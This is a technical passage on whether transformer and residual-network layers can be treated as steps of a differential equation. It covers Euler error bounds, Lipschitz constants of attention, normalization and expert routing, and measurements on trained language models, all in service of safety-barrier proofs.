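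Sander and colleagues give an example in which the distance really doesn't shrink. The state is a single number that starts at 0, the weights alternate between $+1$ and $-1$, and each layer adds $w_l^2/N$. Every layer therefore adds $1/N$, and the network outputs 1. For the differential equation, they interpolate the weights between layers. A weight on its way from $+1$ to $-1$ passes through 0, where the velocity vanishes. At a fraction $u$ of the way from one layer to the next the velocity is $(1-2u)^2$, and its average is

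$$\int_0^1 (1-2u)^2\,du = \frac{1}{3}.$$

The equation's solution ends at 1/3 regardless of how many layers the network has. In this example $\Lambda = 0$ and $C_N = 4N$, so the bound is 2 at every depth, while the true distance is 2/3.

A gap of this size can determine whether a state is safe. With $h = 0.5 - x$, the continuous trajectory never has $h$ below 1/6, but the network's state crosses the boundary about halfway through the stack. Checking only the continuous trajectory would miss this problem, but checking the barrier condition at the layer depths would reveal it, because the velocity there is 1 even when $h$ is close to zero.

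In one dimension, two solutions of the same differential equation never cross, but the trajectories of a residual network can. Sander and colleagues observed such crossings in a 300-layer network trained on the function $-x^2/2$. For two states to swap order in one layer, their updates must differ by more than the distance between them. So at least one layer update in that network has a Lipschitz constant above 1.

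### One network, several equations

The alternating example fails because we interpolated the weights between layers. If we interpolate the updates instead, the velocity is 1 throughout, since every layer has the same update, and the solution ends at 1 with no error. The distance between a network and its differential equation is therefore meaningful only once we specify which equation we mean.

Another choice is to hold each layer's field constant until the next layer, so that $F(t,x) = f(x,w_l)$ for $t$ between $l/N$ and $(l+1)/N$. Within a step, the weights no longer change. If $|f| \le V$, a single step has an error of at most $\frac{1}{2}\Lambda V/N^2$, as in the earlier comparison of one layer with its exact flow. Adding up these errors, and allowing each to grow through the remaining layers, gives

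$$|x_l - x(l/N)| \le \frac{V}{2N}\left(e^{\Lambda}-1\right).$$

This bound shrinks with depth even if neighbouring layers have nothing in common, as long as $V$ and $\Lambda$ don't grow with $N$.

Sander and colleagues prove a bound of the same form for a method that reduces the memory needed for training. Training normally stores the state at every layer. Their method instead recovers the states by running the layers backward with Euler steps, and the recovery error is at most about $(e^\Lambda - 1)V/N$, whether or not neighbouring layers are similar.

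Running layers backward also tests whether they are small steps, and an ordinary network failed this test. Sander and colleagues tried to train ResNet-101, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They used states recovered by running layers backward in only one stage of 23 blocks, but the gradients were still too inaccurate for training to work. The method worked on a network with 100 blocks per stage, where all blocks in a stage started with the same pretrained weights. Fine-tuning the separate blocks this way raised the network's accuracy from 73.1% to 75.1%.

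An ordinary barrier depends only on the state, so it is enough to hold the field constant within each layer. But the second-order barrier of Silvestre and colleagues needs a field that varies smoothly from layer to layer, and the bound with $C_N$ applies again to such a field.

### When training keeps neighbouring layers similar

Sander and colleagues prove a positive result for linear networks, where $f(x,w_l) = w_l x$ with matrices $w_l$. The matrices must start with norm at most 1/4, and neighbouring matrices must start within a constant times $1/N$ of each other. The initial loss must also be small. For data with identity covariance, it must be below about 0.0016, so the network must have nearly solved its task before training begins.

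Under gradient flow, the continuous version of gradient descent, neighbouring matrices then stay within a constant times $1/N$ of each other throughout training. If the initial weights also approach a fixed function of depth at rate $1/N$, the trained weights approach a fixed function of depth too, and the network converges to a linear differential equation.

When each layer changes the state only slightly, neighbouring layers receive nearly the same input and nearly the same error signal from the layers after them. Training therefore changes them in nearly the same way, so layers that start out similar stay similar. But this gives no reason to expect initial differences to disappear.

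*Implicit Regularization of Deep Residual Networks Towards Neural ODEs* (Marion, Wu and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to nonlinear networks. Each layer multiplies the state by a matrix, applies an activation function (a nonlinear function of each number separately), multiplies by a second matrix, and adds $1/N$ times the result to the state. The activation function must be smooth. The first matrix starts as the same random matrix in every layer, and the second starts at zero. If training uses gradient flow with clipped gradients and stops after a fixed time $T$, the weights of neighbouring layers differ by at most $K/N$, and the network converges to a differential equation as $N$ grows. The constant $K$ can grow exponentially with $T$, although the differences grew much more slowly in an experiment with synthetic data.

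Marion and colleagues need further conditions for unlimited training time, including a network width of at least a constant times the number of training examples. Their result for finite training time also covers other layer updates that are twice differentiable, zero at the zero state, and Lipschitz for any bounded set of weights. They give a modified, Lipschitz version of the transformer as an example, so it remains open whether standard attention qualifies.

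They then trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and judged from plots whether the weights varied smoothly across layers. Two common activation functions are GELU, which is smooth, and ReLU, which has a corner at zero.

| Activation | Initial weights | Test accuracy | Smooth across layers after training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (linear) | Same in every layer | 59.8% | Yes |
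| None (linear) | Independent | 59.6% | No |
| GELU | Same in every layer | 79.9% | Yes |
| GELU | Independent | 85.7% | No |
| ReLU | Same in every layer | 88.1% | No |
| ReLU | Independent | 88.4% | No |

The only networks that ended up smooth were those that started with identical layers and did not use ReLU. The most accurate networks in the table are not smooth. Marion and colleagues acknowledge that networks with the structure of a differential equation are somewhat less accurate, and that starting from identical layers is less common than starting from independent ones. They cite earlier work that suggests the limit for independent weights is instead a differential equation with random noise, which a deterministic barrier theorem would not cover.

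Keeping neighbouring layers similar may also help a network perform well on new data. *Generalization bounds for neural ordinary differential equations and deep residual networks* (Marion, 2023) derives a bound on how much worse a network can do on new data than on its training data, and this bound depends on the size of the difference between successive weight matrices. It, too, is for networks with the factor $1/N$.

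### What the factor 1/N assumes

For one trained network, the factor $1/N$ is only notation. It becomes an assumption in a theorem where $N$ grows, because the updates must then shrink like $1/N$ while the bounds on $f$ stay the same.

Building the factor into the code doesn't guarantee this either. Sander and colleagues added it to ResNet-101 and reached 77.9% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 77.8% without it. Accuracy may have barely changed because training produced a larger $f$ to make up for the factor. The factor did help very deep networks that behaved badly without it, in which all layers of a stage use the same weights.

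Two recent convergence claims for transformers depend on this assumption. *Flowing Through Layers* (Fein-Ashley, 2025) considers the layer $x_{l+1} = x_l + \frac{1}{N}f(x_l)$, where $f$ is the sum of attention and a feed-forward block. If $f$ is Lipschitz, the layer states differ from the solution of $dx/dt = f(x)$ by at most a constant times $1/N$.

The theorem uses the same $f$ in every layer, so $\partial F/\partial t$ is zero. With no differences between layers to account for, the theorem reduces to the standard convergence result for Euler's method. An ordinary transformer, however, has separate weights in each layer. Fein-Ashley justifies the Lipschitz assumption by the smoothness of the operations and by common regularization. Smoothness alone isn't enough, since $x^2$ is smooth on the whole line but its slope is unbounded. Determining whether attention has a finite $\Lambda$ requires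 a separate argument.

The same work has a second theorem, about contraction, that would be very useful for barriers if it held. Suppose that for some number $\lambda$,

$$(f(x)-f(y))\cdot(x-y) \le \lambda|x-y|^2$$

for every pair of states. In continuous time, the distance between two trajectories then grows by at most $e^{\lambda t}$, so a negative $\lambda$ makes errors from early layers fade. The theorem claims the same rate for the layers. The rotation from earlier is a counterexample: it satisfies the condition with $\lambda = 0$, yet each Euler step multiplies the distance between two states by $\sqrt{1+\tau^2}$. The proof assumes that a small enough step makes $1 + 2\lambda\tau + \Lambda^2\tau^2$ at most $e^{2\lambda\tau}$, and for the rotation no positive step does.

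The distance between two states still shrinks at every layer if $\lambda$ is negative and $\tau < 2|\lambda|/\Lambda^2$, though possibly more slowly than in the flow. For the rotation with an inward pull $c$, the bound on $\tau$ becomes $\tau < 2c/(1+c^2)$, which is essentially the condition that kept the state in the disc.

The second claim, in Mabrok (2026), *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, allows the layers to differ. Its Proposition 7.2 states that the layers converge to $dx/dt = v(x,t)$ as their number $N$ goes to infinity, "with appropriately scaled residual updates" equal to $v/N$. This assumes that one velocity field $v$ describes the updates at every depth, which is what we would have to show for a trained model. The proposition also includes no smoothness or Lipschitz condition on $v$ and gives no error for a finite $N$. We therefore can't use it to determine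 how far 36 existing layers are from a flow.

Mabrok also reports measurements on several language models that are consistent with a smooth surface of states. The smoothness describes the shape of the set of states that different inputs produce. Even if that set is perfectly smooth at every layer, consecutive layers can move states across it in unrelated directions.

### Measurements on trained language models

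On questions from five school and university subjects, each layer of Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with 36 layers, changed the state by an average of 24.5% of its length. *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (Kayal and Dashti, 2026) reports this figure as the average error from predicting that a layer would leave the state unchanged.

Over 36 layers, the relative updates add up to about nine. If we set $\tau = 1/36$, the vector field therefore moves the state, on average, roughly nine times its own length per unit of time. A few large steps near the ends of the network probably account for much of the total.

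In their main experiment, Kayal and Dashti fit a single linear map for each subject and use it at every layer to predict the next state from the true current one. The average error over 57 subjects is 18.4%. In the interior layers, the map explains about 99% of the squared length of the next state, and the result is similar for seven models from the Qwen and Llama families. The fit is much worse in the first few layers and the last, with the map explaining none of the squared length at the first layer and 73% at the last.

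A map that works at every layer would make $\partial F/\partial t$ zero, but this result is weaker evidence for one smooth flow than it looks, because most of the next state is just the current state carried over, as Kayal and Dashti point out. It is fairer to compare the map's error with the size of the update. On the five subjects, the shared map's error was 19.0%, against 24.5% for predicting no change, so the part that the map misses is on average still 78% as large as the update.

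That figure is also hard to interpret because the layers at the two ends dominate it. The reported fits imply that four of the 36 steps produce nearly half of the total error. In the interior, explaining 99% leaves an error of about 10% of the state's length. Whether that is a good fit depends on the size of the updates there, since a 10% error is about a third of a 30% update but nearly all of an 11% update.

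In *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear and Does Not Descend Its Own Density*, Quemy (2026) fitted the steps themselves for Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, two small open language models with 12 and 24 layers. Quemy ran 25,000 Wikipedia articles through the smaller model and recorded the state at each layer. For each token (a word or word fragment) in the vocabulary, he then averaged the states at each layer over all the positions where that token came next, which gave 25,268 trajectories.

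He then asked how much of each layer's step an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a fixed vector) can predict. The non-affine part is whatever a more flexible model can predict of the remainder. To check the method, he added a known nonlinear term to artificial data, measured how much of it the flexible model found, and used that measurement to correct his result.

On Pythia-160M, the non-affine share of the step was about 3.4% for averaged trajectories. For 64,000 individual states, it ranged from 2% to 25% across layers, with a median of 17%. Averaging over contexts removes much of a layer's nonlinearity, so the figure for individual states is the relevant one for safety. Even that figure may be too low for the layer as a whole, because a layer's effect on one position also depends on the other positions through attention, which a map from a single vector cannot capture.

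These full-width figures come from the smaller model only. On Pythia-410M, Quemy compressed the states to between 8 and 64 numbers and found that a quadratic map outperformed an affine one at all 24 layers for the smaller widths. At 64 numbers it did better at only 9 of the 24, apparently because there was too little data. But compression alone can create this pattern. In a control on Pythia-160M, an artificial flow that was affine at full width produced 88% of the quadratic map's advantage when compressed to 16 numbers.

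The 3% and 17% figures don't measure smoothness across depth, because Quemy fits a separate map to each layer. Two neighbouring layers could push the state in opposite directions and both still score as perfectly affine. An affine layer also isn't necessarily close to its own flow. For example, the rotation is exactly linear, but its Euler steps leave the disc at every step size.

The averaged trajectories provide some indirect evidence of continuity. Quemy simulated trajectories by chaining the fitted steps and adding fresh random noise at every layer to represent what the fit had missed. Midway through the network, the simulated tokens had only 0.53 times the spread of the real ones. When each simulated token instead kept the sequence of deviations of one real token, the spread was between 0.93 and 1.19 times the real one until the final step. So a token's deviation from the typical step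 seems to persist from layer to layer. The simulation doesn't measure how much it persists, or whether that is enough to make $C_N/N$ small.

Two other observations bear on the constants in the bound. Quemy notes that the length of the residual-stream state grows with depth, so an update of fixed size is a smaller relative change in later layers. In the averaged trajectories, a shift common to all tokens typically accounts for 76% of the squared step length. This shift adds to the speed $V$ but not to the Lipschitz constant $\Lambda$, so large updates don't by themselves imply a large $\Lambda$.

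### Comparing neighbouring layers directly

The most direct comparison is between consecutive updates along a model's actual path. *Truth as a Trajectory* (Damirchi, Meza De la Jara et al., 2026) defines two suitable measures, the length of each update and the cosine of the angle between one update and the next. The cosine is 1 if both point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The paper uses these measures to separate correct from incorrect answers in Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B. Update length was the most informative of the paper's simple measures, though none consistently matched the models' own accuracy. The distance bound requires neighbouring updates to be similar, and how well a measure classifies answers doesn't show whether they are.

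The cosine translates into the bound as follows. If two neighbouring updates both have length $G$ and the cosine between them is $c$, they differ by $G\sqrt{2(1-c)}$. The acceleration is about $N^2$ times this difference, so

$$\frac{C_N}{2N} \approx \frac{N}{2}\,G\sqrt{2(1-c)}.$$

With 36 layers and a cosine of 0.9 between consecutive updates, the bound is about eight layer updates, before the exponential factor makes it larger. Updates that look well aligned can therefore leave the bound too loose to be useful. If the update direction turned steadily through one radian over the whole network, the cosine would be about 0.9996.

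The cosine mixes two effects, however, because the state has moved between the two updates and the weights have changed as well. We can separate them by running layer $l$ a second time, on the state that it has just produced:

$$g_{l+1}(x_{l+1}) - g_l(x_l) = \big[g_{l+1}(x_{l+1}) - g_l(x_{l+1})\big] + \big[g_l(x_{l+1}) - g_l(x_l)\big].$$

The first bracket is the difference between two layers' updates at the same state, and it corresponds to $\partial F/\partial t$. The second is the change in one layer's update when the state moves, and its length is at most $G$ times the Lipschitz constant of that update.

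Comparing the weights of neighbouring layers would be easier, but it can mislead. In the alternating example, the weights are as different as possible, but the updates are identical. Reordering the hidden units in a real feed-forward block likewise changes its weight matrices but not the function it computes. Marion and colleagues' plots of individual weights have the same limitation, although layers that started from independent random weights are unlikely to differ only in the order of their hidden units.

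None of these experiments on language models isolates the first bracket. If it is nearly as large as the updates, a smooth interpolation between layers has no useful error bound, and it would be better for a proof to use a field held constant within each layer. The error then depends on the size of the updates, which is easy to measure, and on $\Lambda$, which has to hold for every pair of states in the region the proof covers.

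## Do normalization and attention meet the Lipschitz assumptions?

The bounds on the distance between a model's layers and its differential equation require the layer update to have a finite Lipschitz constant. The update in a standard pre-norm transformer has one because normalization limits the size of attention's inputs. But the worst-case constant is enormous, and much of it comes from token vectors close to zero. Models that send each token to a few selected experts generally have no finite Lipschitz constant.

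### Attention on inputs of any size

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant. An example with three tokens shows why. Let each token be a single number that serves as its own query, key and value, and let the tokens be $0$, $s$ and $-s$. The first token's scores are all zero, so its attention weights are all 1/3 and its output is 0.

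Now move the first token slightly, to $x$. Its scores become $x^2$, $xs$ and $-xs$, which tilts the weights toward the token at $s$. At $x = 0$, the output rises at the rate

$$\frac{1 + 2s^2}{3}.$$

For $s = 10$, the rate is 67, and moving the first token from 0 to 0.5 changes its output from 0 to 9.9. For $s = 100$, the rate is about 6,667. Since $s$ can be arbitrarily large, no single Lipschitz constant holds for all inputs.

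The Lipschitz problem in attention comes from multiplying token vectors together, not from softmax. Each score is the product of two token vectors, and the weights computed from the scores then multiply a third. Large tokens make the weights change faster and also put the values further apart. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that softmax has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2 and measures values close to that limit on attention scores: 0.4995 for Qwen3 and 0.4999 for GPT-2.

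If every token has length at most $R$, a finite Lipschitz constant exists, because a continuously differentiable function has a bounded slope on a closed, bounded set. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) calls this restriction mild because a model has only finitely many possible inputs. That argument doesn't give a value for $R$, and it doesn't cover a controller that edits the state, since the edited states need not come from any text. Normalization does give a value in both pre-norm and post-norm models, because attention receives normalized vectors, whose maximum length depends only on the normalization parameters.

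### How the constant depends on text length

Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, worked out how large the constant is for one attention head. Let $V$ be the value matrix, and let $A$ combine the query and key matrices with the usual scaling, so that the score is $s_{ij} = x_i^\top A^\top x_j$. Write $\bar{x}_i = \sum_j A_{ij}x_j$ for the average token that position $i$ sees, where $A_{ij}$ are the attention weights. If each token $x_j$ shifts by a small $\delta_j$, the output at position $i$ shifts by

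$$V\Big[\sum_j A_{ij}\delta_j \;+\; \sum_j A_{ij}(x_j - \bar{x}_i)\,x_i^\top A^\top\delta_j \;+\; \sum_j A_{ij}(x_j-\bar{x}_i)\,x_j^\top A\,\delta_i\Big].$$

The first sum is the average of the shifts. The other two describe how the weights change as the keys and the query move. In the three-token example, the average contributes 1/3, the moving query contributes $2s^2/3$, and the moving keys contribute nothing because $x_i = 0$.

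Castin and colleagues bound these terms for $n$ tokens of length at most $R$. For masked attention, the kind that text-generating models use, the Lipschitz constant is at most

$$\sqrt{3}\,\|V\|\sqrt{\|A\|^2R^4(n+1) + n}.$$

Here $\|\cdot\|$ is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. For long texts the bound grows like $\sqrt{n}$. The version for unmasked attention has $4n+1$ in place of $n+1$.

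Some inputs do produce this growth. Suppose every position puts nearly all its attention on the same token, and $V$ is the identity. Shifting that token by a distance of 1 shifts all $n$ outputs by about 1, and the combined length of $n$ unit shifts is $\sqrt{n}$. For this $V$, Castin and colleagues prove that the constant is at least $\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{n-1}$ for every $n$ up to $1 + e^{2\beta R^2}$, where $\beta$ depends on the eigenvalues of $A$. In pretrained BERT and GPT-2, two older language models, $\beta R^2$ is between about 100 and 1,000, so the result covers every practical text length.

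For extremely long texts another bound is better, because it doesn't contain $n$:

$$\|V\|\,\big(1 + 3\|A\|R^2\big)\,e^{2\|A\|R^2}.$$

The constant can actually grow exponentially, like $\frac{\beta}{2}R^2e^{\beta R^2}$ as $R$ increases, when $V$ is the identity and there are about $e^{2\beta R^2}$ tokens. But at $\beta R^2 = 100$ this takes roughly $10^{87}$ tokens, so the $\sqrt{n}$ bound is the relevant one.

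The third theorem fixes the number of tokens and makes all the token vectors longer. Attention at each position then concentrates on the token with the highest score, and for almost every arrangement of tokens the constant levels off at no more than $\|V\|\sqrt{n}$. The exceptions are arrangements with a tie for the highest score, such as the example above, where the constant keeps growing like $s^2$. A barrier proof can't simply leave out the ties, because a connected region must contain one if the highest-scoring token differs between two parts of it.

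The factor $\sqrt{n}$ depends on how we measure distance. Castin and colleagues add up the squared shifts at all positions. Suppose we instead define the distance between two states as the largest distance at any one position. In the case where all positions attend to one token, the ratio is then 1. In general, the formula for the shift gives a constant of at most

$$\|V\|\big(1 + 2\|A\|R^2\big)$$

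for every text length. The Euler error bounds work in any norm, and the toxicity barrier of Silvestre and colleagues depends only on the last token, so text length need not enter such a proof. The other factor remains large. Since $\beta$ is at most $\|A\|$, the expression in brackets is at least about 200 in BERT and GPT-2.

The query and key matrices also differ greatly between models. *Rank-Aware Spectral Bounds on Attention Logits for Stable Low-Precision Training* (2026) gives the spectral norm of their product, before scaling, for every layer of four models. The norm averages 4.9 in Mistral-7B and 584 in Llama-2-70B. Within GPT-2 XL it ranges from 56 to 484, so a single constant for all layers would be pessimistic for most of them. These norms alone aren't enough to rank the models by sensitivity, because the Lipschitz constant also depends on the learned scales of the normalization.

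### Local constants of attention

A bound that uses the actual attention weights can be much smaller. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, prove that the local constant at a given input is at most

$$\|V\|\big(\|P\| + 2\mu\,\|X\|^2\|A\|\big),$$

where $P$ is the matrix of attention weights, $X$ is the matrix of token vectors, and $\mu$ is the largest local sensitivity of the softmax at any position. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two largest weights at a position, its sensitivity is at most $p_1(1 - p_1 + p_2)$. When two tokens share the attention equally, this is 0.5. When one token has 99% of the weight, it is at most 0.02, and for weights spread evenly over 1,000 tokens it is 0.001. Attention is therefore most sensitive when it is divided between a few tokens.

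On 5,000 photographs, this bound was tighter than earlier ones for every head and layer of ViT-L, a transformer that classifies images. In the worst case, it can grow in proportion to $n$. The bound applies at a single input, so a proof for a region has to use its largest value in that region.

Castin and colleagues measured the local Lipschitz constant on excerpts of 2 to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and from news articles. In BERT, and in a GPT-2 with random weights, it grew roughly like $n^{1/4}$, where $n$ is the number of tokens. If that rate continued, the constant would be about 3.2 times larger at 10,000 tokens than at 100.

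They also constructed inputs to try to maximize sensitivity, placing one token along an eigenvector of $A$ and all the others together at another point on the same line. On these inputs the constant grew like $\sqrt{n}$. For BERT, the constructed tokens had about the same norm as real ones. The random GPT-2 reached this rate only when the tokens had norm 100, while its real tokens average about 28.

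In the pretrained GPT-2, by contrast, the Lipschitz constant could grow faster than $\sqrt{n}$ on ordinary text. Castin and colleagues trace this to the model's learned position encodings, which make the magnitude of the normalized tokens vary with the length of the text. The faster growth is consistent with the theorem because $R$ changes with $n$. But a trained text generator may not have the milder growth rate of $n^{1/4}$.

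### What normalization adds

Many recent models use RMSNorm, a version of layer normalization that skips the subtraction of the mean. For a token vector $x$ with $d$ entries, let $r = |x|/\sqrt{d}$ be the root mean square of the entries. Then

$$\mathrm{norm}(x) = \frac{\gamma\,x}{\sqrt{r^2 + \varepsilon}},$$

where $\gamma$ is a learned scale, treated here as a single number, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The output is never longer than $\gamma\sqrt{d}$, which is the $R$ that attention needs.

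To find the sensitivity, write $\sigma = \sqrt{r^2+\varepsilon}$ and differentiate:

$$J = \frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\left(I - \frac{xx^\top}{d\,\sigma^2}\right).$$

A small shift at right angles to $x$ leaves $r$ unchanged to first order, so the output shifts by $\gamma/\sigma$ times as much. For a shift along $x$, the numerator and the denominator grow together, and the factor is only $\gamma\varepsilon/\sigma^3$. The local constant is therefore

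$$\|J\| = \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{r^2+\varepsilon}}.$$

Unless the token is tiny, this is close to $\gamma/r$, which grows like $1/|x|$ as the token shrinks. The small constant $\varepsilon$ caps it at $\gamma/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, about 316 for $\gamma = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$. Layer normalization works the same way, with the standard deviation of the entries in place of $r$.

Normalization bounds attention's input, which makes attention's Lipschitz constant finite, and it contributes a factor of $\gamma/\sqrt{r^2+\varepsilon}$ to the constant of the update. If we make every token ten times longer, the normalized vectors hardly change, so attention and the feed-forward block produce nearly the same update. A shift of a given size is then ten times smaller relative to the state, so the local constant falls by a factor of about ten. Quemy found that the state grows longer with depth, so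 this effect should lower the constant in later layers, although larger weights could cancel it.

With the cap in place, the Lipschitz assumption holds. *Interleaved Resampling and Refitting* (2026) uses an input-independent bound on the normalization's Jacobian to bound the sensitivity of an entire pre-norm transformer by a constant that depends only on its parameters and architecture. This bound fills the gap left by Fein-Ashley's appeal to smoothness, at least for blocks that start with this kind of normalization. Attention without normalization does not meet the assumption.

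A proof can avoid the factor of 316 by covering only states whose tokens all have $r \ge r_{\min}$. The layers then have to keep every token out of a ball around zero, which is itself a barrier problem, with

$$h_i(x) = |x_i|^2 - d\,r_{\min}^2.$$

This $h_i$ is convex, so it needs no curvature margin. It stays nonnegative whenever the update $g_i$ satisfies $2x_i\cdot g_i \ge -h_i(x)$. The feed-forward block normalizes the stream after attention has added to it, so the attention and feed-forward updates must each satisfy this inequality.

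### One whole layer

*Spectral-Guided Diffusion* (2026) combines the parts for a pre-norm layer. If $L_a$ and $L_m$ are the constants of attention and the feed-forward block, and $L_1$ and $L_2$ those of the normalizations before them, the layer as a whole has a constant of at most

$$(1 + L_1L_a)(1 + L_2L_m).$$

Subtracting 1 gives a bound for the layer update alone. For a feed-forward block with two weight matrices, $L_m$ is at most the product of their spectral norms and the maximum slope of the activation function, which is about 1.13 for GELU. Some models use the square of ReLU, whose slope grows without limit, so their feed-forward blocks need bounded inputs for the same reason as attention.

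The bound on the layer's Lipschitz constant depends heavily on token length. If $L_a = L_m = 1$ and $\gamma = 1$, the bound is $1.1^2 = 1.21$ at $r = 10$. With the same weights, it rises to $317^2$, or about 100,000, near $r = 0$.

Measured sensitivities of trained layers are nearer the small end. *No Free Swap* (2026) estimated the spectral norm of each layer's "residual Jacobian" on test inputs for two 24-layer models. In GPT-2 Medium, the average norm fell from 1.82 at layer 1 to 0.75 at layer 20, and was much higher at both ends of the network. In Pythia-410M, it was between 1.05 and 1.53 in layers 6 to 12, and between 2.0 and 12.3 in the layers after that. The norm changes by at most 1 depending on whether it includes the part of the state that a layer carries over, so the update's Lipschitz constant is of order 1 in the middle of both networks and of order 10 in some late layers of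 Pythia.

These values are only lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant a proof would need, because that constant must be at least as large as the largest local constant anywhere in the region, and test inputs cover a tiny part of the space. Even these lower bounds are too large to ignore, since a constant of 1 per layer already made the error bound for 32 layers useless.

*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) examined the directions in which layers move the state in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. In every layer, about 98% of the eigenvalues of the average Jacobian come in complex pairs, each of which rotates a plane while stretching or shrinking it. This share alone is weak evidence of a problem for barriers, even though rotation took Euler steps out of the disc at every step size. A random matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the size for Llama 3.1 8B, has only about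 50 real eigenvalues, so about 99% of its eigenvalues are complex too. The effect on a barrier depends on how far each plane turns and how much it shrinks.

### Pre-norm and post-norm

A pre-norm layer is a plain Euler step, $x + g(x)$, and nothing rescales the stream afterwards. The theorems with global margins assume a compact safe set, which seems to rule out a state that can keep growing. This is a minor problem with finitely many layers. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) points out that in a pre-norm model with RMSNorm, every weight matrix acts on normalized vectors and the outputs remain controlled in scale. We can therefore use the weights to calculate an upper bound $G$ on the length of a token's update in any layer. After $N$ layers, a token that started with length $|x_0|$ has length at most $|x_0| + NG$. Tokens close to zero are harder to handle.

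A post-norm layer computes $\mathrm{norm}(x + g(x))$, which maps every token to a fixed ellipsoid, or to a sphere if the learned scale is the same for all entries. The state therefore stays on a compact surface, but the layer divides by the length of $x + g(x)$, which can be small even when $x$ is not. On the unit sphere, $|x + g(x)| \ge 1 - |g(x)|$, so if updates are at most half as long as the state, rescaling can at most double the distance between two tokens. If an update can cancel the state, only $\varepsilon$, the small constant in the normalization's denominator, limits the sensitivity.

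The rescaling also removes the advantage of flat barriers. Let $e$ be a fixed unit vector and let the safe part of the unit sphere be $e\cdot y \le -0.5$, so that $h = -0.5 - e\cdot y$ is linear. Suppose a token $y$ starts on the boundary and receives an update of length 0.5 at right angles to both $y$ and $e$. Before rescaling, $h$ is still 0. The vector now has length 1.118, and dividing by this length changes $e\cdot y$ from $-0.5$ to $-0.447$, so the token ends outside the safe set, at $h \approx -0.053$.

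A pre-norm layer with the same linear $h$ and the same update would have stayed on the boundary. The difference comes from the geometry of the sphere. If $v$ is the full displacement from one point of the unit sphere to another, then $x\cdot v = -\frac{1}{2}|v|^2$, so every step has a small component toward the centre. This component changes $h$ by up to

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,|\nabla h\cdot x|\,|v|^2$$

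to first order. A post-norm proof has to add this amount to the curvature margin. In some places the effect is favourable. If the safe set is $e\cdot y \le 0.5$, which covers more than half of the sphere, the same kind of step moves the token further into safety.

Castin and colleagues describe pre-norm as the more common arrangement today. It is also simpler for a barrier proof, provided the tokens stay away from zero.

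### Experts that switch on and off

Mixture-of-experts models replace the single feed-forward block with many blocks, called experts. For each token, a router scores the experts, and the layer runs only the $k$ highest-scoring ones and adds up their outputs with weights that depend on the scores. Some versions of Qwen3 work this way.

The output can jump where the $k$-th and $(k+1)$-th highest expert scores are equal. Suppose a token is a single number $x$ and the layer runs one of two experts, so $k = 1$. The first runs when $x > 0$ and always outputs $-1$, and the second runs otherwise and always outputs $+1$. The inputs $0.0005$ and $-0.0005$ are 0.001 apart, but their outputs are 2 apart, a ratio of 2,000. Halving the distance between the inputs doubles the ratio, so no Lipschitz constant exists on any interval around 0. For larger $k$, if the other experts keep their weights, the jump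 is the swapped expert's weight times the difference between the outgoing and incoming experts' outputs, so it vanishes only if those outputs are equal at the boundary.

Attention with very long token vectors approaches the behaviour of top-$k$ routing, since each position then effectively selects one token. When tokens are nearly tied, attention's Lipschitz constant is large but finite, whereas top-$k$ routing is discontinuous. The whole-layer bound in *Spectral-Guided Diffusion* covers attention and ordinary feed-forward projections but not the routing step.

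The discontinuity affects the continuous-time model more than the layers. In the example, a trajectory that starts at $x = 1$ reaches 0 after one unit of time, and no ordinary solution exists beyond that point, because the velocity is negative for $x > 0$ and positive at 0. The Euler steps are still defined and move back and forth around 0. An error bound would also have to include the full jump in velocity at every layer where the flow and the actual state are on opposite sides of a routing boundary.

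The one-step inequality still holds, because it uses the update only at the state where the layer computes it. A proof for a region has to cover every selection the router might make there. With 8 active experts out of 128, a single token has about 1.4 trillion possible selections, but 128 checks are enough if $h$ depends on only one position and the routing weights sum to 1. The strengthened condition then only needs to hold with each expert in turn at full weight, because the part that depends on the update, $\nabla h\cdot g - \frac{M}{2}|g|^2$, is concave in $g$. This test is conservative, since it includes experts that the router would never choose for that token.

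### Transformers with enforced Lipschitz constants

Designers can also change the architecture so that a small Lipschitz constant holds by construction. Kim and colleagues replaced the dot product in the attention score with a negative squared distance between query and key, and computed both with the same matrix. This L2 attention is Lipschitz on inputs of any size, and the bound on its constant grows like $\sqrt{n}\log n$.

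*Lipschitz Normalization for Self-Attention Layers with Application to Graph Neural Networks* (Dasoulas, Scaman and Virmaux, 2021) instead divides the attention scores by a quantity that depends on the size of the input. With scores between $-1$ and $1$ and one output per token, the bound on the Lipschitz constant is $e + \sqrt{8} \approx 5.5$ for any number of tokens. The change improved graph networks with 10 to 30 layers. In a text of 1,000 tokens, however, scores in that range can't give any token more than about 0.7% of the attention, so a language model could no longer focus on one word.

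Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, went furthest with language models. They removed layer normalization, scaled the attention scores by $1/d$ instead of $1/\sqrt{d}$, and limited the norm of every weight matrix after each training step. They also replaced the residual addition with an average:

$$x_{l+1} = \frac{N-1}{N}\,x_l + \frac{1}{N}\,\mathrm{block}_l(x_l).$$

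If each block has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so does each step. Distance was measured by the largest change at any position. The Lipschitz bound for the whole model was calculated by first limiting the size of the activations and then combining the constants layer by layer. The larger models have 145 million parameters and predict the next token of internet text.

| Largest weight norm allowed | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Largest activation seen |
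|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (standard model) | None | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| 16 | $10^{264}$ | 39.5% | 160 |
| 8 | $10^{110}$ | 36.5% | 292 |
| 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |

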